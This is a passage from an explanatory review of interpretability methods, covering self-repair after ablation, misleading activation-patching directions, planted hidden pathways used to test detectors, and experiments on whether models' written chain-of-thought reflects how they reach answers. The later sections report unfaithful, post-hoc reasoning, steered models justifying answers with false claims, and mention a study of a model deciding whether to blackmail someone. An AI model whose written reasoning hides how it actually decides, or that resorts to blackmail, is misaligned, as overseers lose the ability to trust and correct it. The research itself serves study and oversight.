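The small model has much more opposition that can be released, and its other heads also compensate for more of the remaining loss. The trend also appeared in OPT, a second family of models. But size cannot be the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70%. In that study, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and tested facts instead of names, and either difference could matter. It is also unclear whether the trend continues in today's much larger commercial models.

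Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that during normal runs in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. When they removed the earlier layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often added something similar instead, most strongly in the early layers. They caution that this compensation may have a different cause from the reversal. The reversal is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers there.

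### Keeping other parts from responding

One remedy is to measure each head's direct effect. In path patching, Wang and colleagues replace one head's output with its output on a different prompt and hold all other heads at their normal values. Backup heads then cannot respond, and the name movers stand out. The MLPs and the final rescaling can still respond, so the result only approximates the direct effect.

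Measuring only direct effects misses heads that work through other heads. For example, the four heads that steer attention away from "John" influence the output mainly by changing what the name movers copy. In Chinchilla, removing early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Researchers therefore need to measure both direct and total effects, and a large gap between them is a reason to look at the later parts of the model.

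The replacement value also matters. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. Setting its output to zero triggered the upward rescaling every time, compared with about 91% of the time when they replaced it with the head's output on other text. They recommend either holding the final scale fixed or not setting outputs to zero.

### Removing parts together

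Joint removal tests directly whether one part can replace another. It also separates the first two cases in the invented table, whose normal output is 7:

| Part removed | Backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Later part only | 7 | 9.5 |
| Both | 4 | 6.5 |

If the later part is a backup, removing it alone doesn't change the output, but removing both parts lowers the output by 3 units. If it is a counterweight, removing it alone raises the output.

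In real models, it is hard to know which parts to remove together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what came next the first time. Removing the five strongest reduced this ability by only 3.6% in GPT-2-large, but by 63.7% in another model. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a community of 443 of the 1,024 heads reduced it by 97.1%, while removing a size-matched control set of other heads reduced it by 2.9%. But removing a different control set, which shared 222 heads with the community, reduced it by 90.5%, so the large loss does not show that all 443 were needed. The small loss in GPT-2-large does not prove self-repair either, because many heads may have been sharing the work from the start.

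The effect of removing heads can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads that help a tiny model, Pythia-14M, distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, removing both did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impossible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) subsets in total. Even the 26 heads of the name circuit have 67 million subsets.

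On its own, Wang and colleagues' circuit reached 87% of the full model's score. To test whether it was complete, they took a sample of subsets of its heads, removed each subset from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the scores. If the full model still did well where the circuit failed, the circuit was missing something. The scores stayed close for ten random subsets and for whole groups such as the name movers. But when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap, the scores differed by as much as 3.09, compared with an original score of 3.56. These subsets mixed heads from several groups and would have been hard to pick by reasoning about what each head does.

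## Edits that give the right answer by an unnatural route

Self-repair can make an important head look dispensable. An internal edit can also change the output exactly as predicted even though the edited part played no role in the normal run, so that part wrongly appears important. The best-studied cases come from activation patching, which copies internal values from one run into another.

### Patching a component or a single direction

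Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of copying one component's values, such as an attention head's output, from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

A component's vector usually carries many pieces of information at once. To isolate one of them, researchers patch only along a direction v, which is a vector of length one. The projection p = v · h gives the position of a state h along that direction. The patch replaces the target's projection with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged:

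h_patched = h_target + (p_source − p_target) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS), a common way to find v, adjusts v by gradient descent until patching along it makes the model give the answer the researcher predicts. The search depends only on the output, so it can return a v that produces this answer by a route the model does not normally use.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Suppose a component has just two numbers. The first is +1 for one kind of prompt and −1 for the other, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second is 0 in every normal run, though changing it would change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

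The source state is (1, 0) and the target state is (−1, 0). Along the diagonal, v = (1/√2, 1/√2), the projections are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2. The patch gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1/√2, 1/√2) = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

| Patch | Resulting state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | – |
| First number only | (1, 0) | None |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
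| Along the diagonal | (0, 1) | Changes |

The difference in the first number determines how far the state moves along the diagonal, and that movement also changes the second number. The output then depends on a value that never occurs in a normal run. Copying the whole component has no effect, because the source's second number is also 0.

The patched model can still behave exactly as if the feature had changed. In a toy network from the same paper, an input x produces the hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is the third value plus twice the second, so the network copies x through the third unit. Patching along the diagonal of the first two units, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, gives the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Patching the third unit also gives 5.

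### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the name circuit of GPT-2 small. An MLP lies between the name movers and the heads that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

The researchers used DAS to find one direction inside this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Each patch used activations from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order, so it should have made the model favour the wrong name. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the names. A reduction above 100% means the model favoured the wrong name on average.

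The MLP's 3,072 internal values feed into an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect on that output. The researchers also removed the part of v that lies in these directions and patched along the remainder. For the running vector, they removed the part of the patching direction that has no effect on the queries, which determine where the three name movers attend.

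| Location | What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Everything | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP | Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | Direction without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Running vector | Everything | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Running vector | Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Running vector | Direction without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

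The MLP rows follow the pattern of the two-number example. The trained direction had a sizeable effect, but most of it vanished without the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly favoured the right name. The direction in the running vector passed the same checks. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction with a stronger effect than the original, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

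They found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, patching along a single direction could change the model's answer, for example from "Paris" to "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. They also showed that ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing an MLP's weights, closely resembles an edit along one such direction in layers 20 to 35. This may explain why other researchers could use ROME to rewrite facts in layers that did not seem to store them. ROME does rewrite the fact, but its success in a layer doesn't show that the original fact was stored there.

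Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two communicating components. The MLP receives the feature in its input, so some of its internal values vary with the feature, and other values can push the output in the direction the later component responds to. They therefore recommend searching in the running vector, because every update to that position passes through it.

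### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that this geometry will be common but deny that it is an illusion. Internal states naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a correct direction will usually have a disconnected part.

In their example, the third unit of the toy network actually carries x. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching along this remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct unit.

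But this calculation uses a vector shorter than one, and the patch formula requires a length of one. With the length corrected, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the correct unit passes. The misleading diagonal also passes, because only one direction affects this small network's output. The test can't distinguish the two here, which supports the broader objection to the toy example. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where many directions affect the MLP's output.

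Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. They interpret the 4.2% of switched answers as a failure to find any relevant structure, compared with about 70% for their own direction in the running vector. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a partial shift from one of them matters. If the logit difference starts at a typical 3.5, a 46.7% reduction would lower the odds in favour of the right name from 33:1 to about 6:1, which is a real effect but too small to switch most answers.

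The objection is stronger for the experiment on facts than for the one on names, where the researchers tested the directions on new names, objects and sentences. In the experiment on facts, they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so the direction may simply force one particular answer.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge another possible description, in which the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, much like a head and its counterweight. In the two-number example, the sum and the difference of the numbers both carry the feature, and the second number is (sum − difference) / 2. For the target, both are −1 and cancel. The diagonal patch sets the sum to 1 and leaves the difference at −1, so the second number becomes (1 + 1) / 2 = 1. The researchers doubt that near-perfect cancellation is common, and the result with random weights supports them.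 Both sides accept that the direction can steer the model, but they disagree about whether that makes it part of the model's own computation.

### How far edits move a model from its normal states

The state (0, 1) was misleading partly because it never occurs in a normal run. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) asked how often edits produce such abnormal states, which they call divergent.

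Simple patching can produce unnatural internal states even when both runs are normal. Suppose all normal states lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. If the normal states form a convex shape, patching individual numbers always stays inside it only if the shape is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

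They then tested three methods on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to a state.
- A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state from a small number of learned features.
- Boundless DAS is a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch.

The earth mover's distance measures how far the edited states diverge from natural ones. It is the smallest average distance by which one set of points must move to match the other. If the natural states were at 0 and 1 and the edited ones at 2 and 3, the distance would be 2. For all three methods, it was larger than when natural states were compared with each other. A state can diverge in ways that make no difference, so this doesn't show that the methods led to wrong conclusions.

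### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation a claim is about. For example, if later layers respond only to the sign of a value, changing it from 3 to 1 has no effect. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that undermines the claim, or if it changes behaviour in contexts the researcher did not test. The same edit can be harmless for the claim that a direction can control the output and pernicious for the claim that the model normally uses it.

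They illustrate a hidden pathway with a small network that chooses class A whenever the sum of three units is positive. Adding the average difference between classes A and B to two class-B states has these results:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
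| First B after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited states lead to class A, as the researcher would predict. The decision for the first comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state, while the decision for the second comes from unit 1, which is also active in one of the natural A states. A success rate of 100% would not show this difference.

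Extending the example shows that an edit can seem safe and still change behaviour elsewhere. The network gets an additional context value that favours a third class, C. Context values between 0.75 and 1 never lead to C in a normal run, but they do after the edit, because unit 3 also contributes to C. This would not show up in an experiment that used only lower context values.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training to reduce divergence. For each patch, they average natural states that have the feature values the patched state should have, and penalise the patched state's distance from this average. In the test with Boundless DAS, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the success rate.

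They also trained DAS on artificial data using only a version of this penalty. Compared with ordinary DAS, the earth mover's distance along the two relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while the success rate stayed above 99%. The resulting directions also worked better on classes absent from the training data. But the penalty reduces harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and the team had no general method for telling them apart. A state closer to normal can still activate a hidden pathway.

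### Planted pathways with known answers

A detector for edits that use a hidden pathway can't be checked on an ordinary model, because nobody knows which successful edits used one. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested 1,405,500 edits in 928 configurations.

One task was to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The other was to choose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit has a threshold just above the highest input it receives on any test prompt. For example, if the highest input is 2.0, a threshold of 2.1 keeps the unit inactive unless an edit raises its input above 2.1.

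The researchers ran each edit with the pathways on and off. If an edit produced the intended answer only with the pathways on, they counted it as a success by the wrong mechanism. They scored how well detectors separated these cases from genuine successes. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In three of the four designs, the pathway pushes individual neurons outside their normal range. In the fourth, it acts through 128 existing neurons. Each stays within its normal range, but their combination is unusual. The table gives the range of scores across models and tasks.

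| Detector | Neurons leave their normal range | Only the combination is unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Procedure proposed by Grant and colleagues | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Keeping later neurons within their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving states towards similar natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states, measured at the point of the edit, was a poor guide to whether a success was genuine. On the pronoun task, edits that used a planted pathway were closer to natural states than genuine successes in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes alter the model's decision, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

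Their own detector repeats the edited run while keeping each neuron further along the network within the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. The high scores in the middle column partly reflect the test's design, because those pathways produce exactly the abnormal activity that the detector removes. The last column shows a harder test, in which no detector was reliable on every model and task. Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the restriction, can also distort the measurement.

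The experiments also show that an optimised patch can easily end up using a hidden pathway. When the researchers trained DAS on models with pathways from the first three designs, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On the "is" or "are" task, the share ranged from below 1% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. When they barred DAS from the directions that carry most of the genuine signal, it still changed the pronoun in 8–26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways.

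When ordinary DAS was applied to GPT-2 on the pronoun task, a penalty for abnormal activity in later layers cut the share of successes that depended on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When the genuine directions were unavailable, the penalty made false successes less common but did not eliminate them. The success rate fell from 66% to 17% in one design and from 34.5% to 30% in another, and 92–100% of the remaining successes used planted pathways.

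Planted pathways do not show how common natural ones are. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended strongly on neurons outside their normal ranges. But on the planted pathways, this test detected 80–94% of those in the first three designs and at most 2.6% of those in the fourth. The low rate therefore shows only that the kind this test detects well is rare. It also does not settle the earlier dispute, because Liu and Chen edited the running vector, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer misleading directions than inside an MLP.

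One unmodified model, Qwen, did show suspicious cases. When only the strongest genuine directions were excluded, about 30% of its successes on the "is" or "are" task depended strongly on abnormal activity (49 of 154 in one test). The researchers had no known answer to check these cases against, so they treat them as candidates that need further investigation.

### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

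DAS compares a network with a simple algorithm by using an alignment map to assign each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network's internal state. Most researchers use linear maps, such as rotations, because they expect networks to represent features as directions.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can match any neural network to any algorithm. Passing the patching test with such a map would give no information about the network.

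A lookup table illustrates this. If every input leaves a different internal state, the table could list the value the algorithm's variable would have for each state. For each changed value, it could also list a state that leads the network to the algorithm's new output. Every patch would then succeed, but the table, rather than the network, would be carrying out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for a more accurate match. Linear maps can still be useful despite the proof, since they cannot store an arbitrary table. But they can also mislead, as the diagonal does even though it is a single direction, the simplest linear case. A useful control is to repeat the search on a network with random weights, as Makelov and colleagues did with one MLP. If the patch works just as well there,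 its success is weak evidence of what the original network learned.

### Restoring an answer without finding the fault

Like a boost to attention, a patch can restore a correct answer without showing why the model failed. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies models that learn separate operations on strings of digits. Each skill is a block of 20 learned input vectors, and the model's own weights stay fixed. One skill shifts 26647378 to the left, giving 66473782. Another swaps each pair of neighbouring digits, which turns 66473782 into 66747328.

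The models performed most skills well individually, but mean accuracy was at most 7.6% when they had to apply two in one call. Accuracy rose to 88.2–100% with two calls, where the second took the first's output as its input. The researchers replaced activations and blocked connections to test possible explanations, but found no failure mechanism common to all cases. They did not treat restored behaviour as proof that they had identified a pathway.

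In the digit example, suppose a patch copies in a state that already contains the shifted string 66473782, and the model then swaps the digits correctly. In the failed run, the model may never have shifted the string, may have shifted it and then lost the result, or may have kept the result in a form that the second skill could not use. The patch would fix any of these problems, so its success doesn't show which one occurred. Comparing the failed run's states before and after each step could narrow this down.

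### Which results apply to attention edits

Makelov and colleagues, Grant and colleagues, and Liu and Chen got their results by editing activation vectors, not attention weights. The general risk also applies to attention edits, because they change the vector that a head passes on, and later layers may respond to that vector in ways that never occur in a normal run.

Attention edits are more limited because the weights are never negative and must sum to one, so a head's result stays within the range of the values it mixes. With the earlier example's values of 0.1, 5 and 2, a patch could produce 8 or −3, but no set of weights could. An attention edit can still produce an unusual mixture, for example after a strong boost.

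Editing attention could also activate a dormant route. Suppose a head never attends to a certain word, but the word's value would raise the score of the right answer. Forcing attention onto the word would then correct the answer through a connection that the model doesn't normally use. The risk is greater if a program searches for weights that produce the desired output, as the one by Lee and colleagues does, because the search, like DAS, selects edits for their success. Knocking out positions and layers chosen in advance involves no such search.

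Researchers have demonstrated the combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction only for patched activations. Sutter and colleagues' proof concerns alignment maps, which a simple attention knockout does not use. The warning about restored answers, however, applies to any edit.

The detector scores do not apply to attention edits, because Liu and Chen did not cover hidden pathways that run through attention. Researchers could still keep later neurons within their normal ranges while an attention edit is in place. If the corrected answer then disappeared, they would have reason to suspect an unnatural route. Even if it remained, the edit could still be working through other attention heads or an unusual combination of neurons.

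## Corrupting written reasoning to see whether the answer depends on it

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to do this, and older chat models do it when the prompt ends with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". Researchers can edit the steps and see whether the answer changes, without touching attention weights or activations.

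The steps a model writes become part of the prefix, so it can use them when it answers. A model that has written "24 × 6 = 144" doesn't have to work out the product again. But the prefix also contains the question, and the model may be able to answer from the question alone. It could choose an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. Anthropic warns that there is no specific reason why written reasoning must reflect how a model reached its answer.

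### Four ways to edit the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used four output edits to test different ways written reasoning could be misleading.

| Edit | What the model does next | Possibility it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Answers at once | The answer was already settled |
| Insert a mistake in one sentence | Continues the reasoning, then answers | The answer was already settled |
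| Reword the first sentences | Continues the reasoning, then answers | The wording carries hidden information |
| Replace all the reasoning with dots | Answers at once | Extra tokens help only by allowing more computation |

Their main model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 samples of reasoning per question, averaging four sentences each. The first two scores in the next table are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the points where they made the edit.

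| Task | Score, cut short | Score, mistake inserted | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
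| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The model depended on its reasoning far more in algebra than in school science. But depending on the reasoning did not always make the model more accurate. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy.

If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the missing steps were not necessary. The model may still have used them when they were present, as with GPT-2's name movers.

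On all eight tasks, inserting a mistake changed more answers than cutting the reasoning short did. So a mistake can change an answer that would have stayed the same with less reasoning. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the model samples the rest of its reasoning again after the mistake and might have reached a different answer even without one.

When dots replaced the reasoning, the model was never more accurate than it was with no reasoning, however many dots there were, and it was slightly less accurate on some tasks. So extra computation alone does not explain the benefit of reasoning. But the model was not trained to use dots, so this result does not rule out hidden work while it processes ordinary words.

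In the rewording test, a second model paraphrased the opening sentences without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost all tasks, so the benefit probably did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by removing the reasoning and checking how often the answer changed. On seven of the eight tasks, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, the answer changed less often as the models got larger and the sums got easier. The researchers conclude that larger models reason less faithfully on most of these tasks. But a larger model is also more likely to reach the same answer without writing any steps, and this test alone cannot show whether it ignores the steps it does write.

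*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies the four edits to reasoning in languages with different amounts of available text and data.

### Three outcomes of an altered step

Suppose a shop has 24 boxes of 6 pens, and 15 of the pens are broken. If a model is asked how many pens work, it might write "24 × 6 = 144" and then "144 − 15 = 129". A researcher changes the first line to "24 × 6 = 154" and lets the model continue.

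| Outcome | What the model might write next | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| It follows the error | "154 − 15 = 139" | 139 |
| It corrects the error | "Wait, 24 × 6 is 144, so 129 pens work" | 129 |
| It ignores the altered step | "Subtracting the broken pens leaves 129" | 129 |

In the last two outcomes, the answer stays the same for different reasons. A model that corrects the error has read the step and compared it with something else, such as its own calculation, while one that ignores the step would have given the same answer whatever the step contained. Lanham and colleagues' score counts both as unchanged, so a low score could mean that a model disregards its reasoning or that it is good at catching mistakes.

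If the model writes "Wait" after the corrupted step, the continuation shows that it detected the error. But the model could also correct the error to 144 internally and write the same sentence as a model that never used the step.

A changed answer can also be ambiguous. If the model answers 135, the edit may have confused it. Planting several errors would help. If planting 134, 154 and 164 produces the answers 119, 139 and 149, the answer clearly depends on the altered step.

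On multiple-choice questions, a model can follow an inserted error and still choose the same answer. In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. After they changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. They cite this as a case of the model picking the option closest to its result, but 7.2% is closer to 6%. If the model had picked the closest option, its answer would not have changed, even though it had followed the error.

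### Scoring each step

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduce the True-Thinking Score, which measures how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects its answer. They change the numbers in a sentence by up to 3, or delete the sentence if it has none. Then they append "The final result is" and measure the probability of the answer the model gives after its full, unedited reasoning.

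They do this twice, once with the earlier steps C intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well (C′). With s for the original step and s′ for the altered one, the score is

N = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

S = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

TTS(s) = (|N| + |S|) / 2

N tests whether the step is necessary when the earlier steps are sound, and S whether it is sufficient to support the answer when they are not. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

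| Earlier steps | Probability of y\*, original step | Probability of y\*, altered step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score is (0.08 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.29. The first comparison alone would have made this step look unimportant.

Most real scores are much lower. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the mean score was about 0.03 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. A later revision of the paper adds newer and larger models. Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. On the MATH benchmark, these made up nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B.

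They also removed many low-scoring steps together, which matters because steps that back each other up can each have little effect when removed alone. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH without the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed. This is good evidence that much of the text is unnecessary for reaching the answer.

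A low score is weaker evidence that the model disregards a step. Because the answer immediately follows the altered step, the model cannot write a correction. If it internally corrects "24 × 6 = 154" and still answers 129, the step gets the same low score as if the model had ignored it.

In one published example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the numbers in the check changed the probability of "cot x" by less than a hundred-billionth. But the step before the check already ends in "cot x", which contains no number to alter, so the answer remained in the text in both comparisons. A check that follows a correct result is also unlikely to change the answer.

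Zhao and colleagues then tried to make models use steps they had apparently disregarded. They chose cases in which the model answered correctly despite an altered step, and added a vector to the internal states at that step, equal to the average difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AMC, another mathematics competition, adding the vector at the most effective layer made 55.0% of the correct answers wrong. A random vector of the same length made 4.0% wrong, and multiplying the attention weights on the step by 100 made 6.2% wrong.

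The random vector had little effect, so an arbitrary disturbance probably wouldn't have the same effect. However, the count includes every wrong answer, not only the one that the altered number implies. The vector may also have stopped the model from correcting an error it had detected, rather than making it use a step it had not been using.

### Answers settled before the first step

If a model has already chosen its answer, its internal state may reveal the choice before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (March 2026), Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso looked for such early answers in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models reason when prompted but are not reasoning models.

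They trained a probe on the model's internal state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" to predict the final yes or no. The table gives the probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | AUC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Is a social interaction acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 |
| Does a historical statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 |
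| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.808–0.961 |
| Does a conclusion follow from the premises? | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy the most. On that task, the models seem to work out much of the answer while they write.

Cox and colleagues tested whether this early information also affects the answer by adding the probe's direction to the model's states as it wrote. This flipped correct answers more often than adding an orthogonal vector of the same length, especially in the larger models. Sometimes the model supported its new answer with a false claim, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it wrote true premises but a conclusion that did not follow from them.

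They made this change at every position after the prompt, including the answer itself. They acknowledge that some of the flips may therefore come from pushing the model directly towards "yes" or "no" rather than from altering a decision it had made earlier. When they repeated the experiments on one reasoning model, the probe had some success in predicting the answer, but steering rarely changed it, so the results are only a limited guide to current reasoning models.

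### Patching the states at the reasoning tokens

Another approach leaves the text alone and replaces the model's internal states at the reasoning tokens. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, published in February, ran eleven models on prompts with and without reasoning. At one layer at a time, they copied states from the run without reasoning into the other run and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. As a control, they patched an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. Their index is

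(D_reasoning − D_control) / (D_reasoning + D_control)

where D is the fall in each case, and they set negative values to zero. Falls of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give an index of 0.5.

On the question-answering dataset StrategyQA, the mean across layers ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.123 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. It was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but did not have the same training in reasoning. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that models often bypass their written reasoning.

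The control is useful, but the evidence for this conclusion is weak. The experiment used only 20 StrategyQA prompts, and the "reasoning" in them was facts and other notes from the dataset, not text the models had written. There was almost no effect on TruthfulQA, but those prompts contained the phrase "Let's think step by step" with no reasoning after it. The results table also lists identical values for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B in every column, which suggests a copying error.

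A low index would be ambiguous even in a larger experiment because, as they point out, earlier layers may already have passed information from the reasoning to later positions.

### Replaced reasoning in a driving model

Written reasoning can strongly influence a decision. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) reports tests of a driving model at the car maker Li Auto. The model receives a camera image and a goal, such as leaving a car park, then writes its reasoning and gives a decision such as "turn right". In a second task, it plans a path as a series of points. Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning and kept the image and the model's parameters the same.

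| Reasoning before the decision | F1 score for navigation | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 72.14% | 1.83 m |
| A fixed text that doesn't fit the scene | 11.84% | 2.00 m |
| The model's own, with directions randomly inverted | 16.80% | 1.88 m |

In most navigation decisions, the model followed the replaced text over what the camera showed, yet its planned paths hardly changed. One likely reason is that the reasoning in the training data can end by stating the decision, as in "the navigation decision is to turn right", so the model may only need to copy the direction. Lin and colleagues argue that the third row rules out a response to surface wording, but inverting the directions changes the words that such a model would copy.

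The reasoning also seems unnecessary for a good decision. Another version of the model was trained on a mixture of examples, half with the reasoning first and half with the decision first. It scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it decided first. This version, at least, could choose a direction from the image before writing any reasoning.

### Planted text and the model's own text

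When an answer follows planted text, the edit shows what the model does after that text, but not that the model's own text had the same influence in the original run. In the pen problem, one model might get its answer entirely from the written steps. Another might work it out from the question but follow the text when the two disagree.

| Reasoning in the prefix | Model that needs the steps | Model that defers to the steps |
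|---|---|---|
| Its own, leading to 129 | 129 | 129 |
| None | A guess | 129 |
| Planted, leading to 139 | 139 | 139 |

The planted error has the same effect on both models. Only removing the reasoning separates them.

Cox and colleagues found the second pattern in the anachronisms task. They took 50 correct responses from each model and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or changed it to imply the opposite answer. In all five models, the misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers, but the ellipsis changed at most 20%, so the models rarely needed their written reasoning to reach the answer.

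A planted mistake may also be off-policy, meaning that the model would very rarely have written that text at that point. The model's reaction could then depend on whether it detects that the text is not its own. Researchers can reduce this problem by having the model generate the replacement.

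## Resampling a reasoning step instead of rewriting it

Resampling gets a replacement sentence from the model itself. Researchers go back to the start of the original sentence and let the model continue from there. Because the model draws its tokens at random, it often writes a different sentence. By repeating this many times, researchers can see how the outcome depends on that sentence.

Two papers from 2025 developed this method. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues) used it to find the most influential sentences in solutions to mathematics problems. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues) applied it to decisions, such as whether to blackmail someone, and compared resampled sentences with handwritten ones.

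### Scoring a sentence

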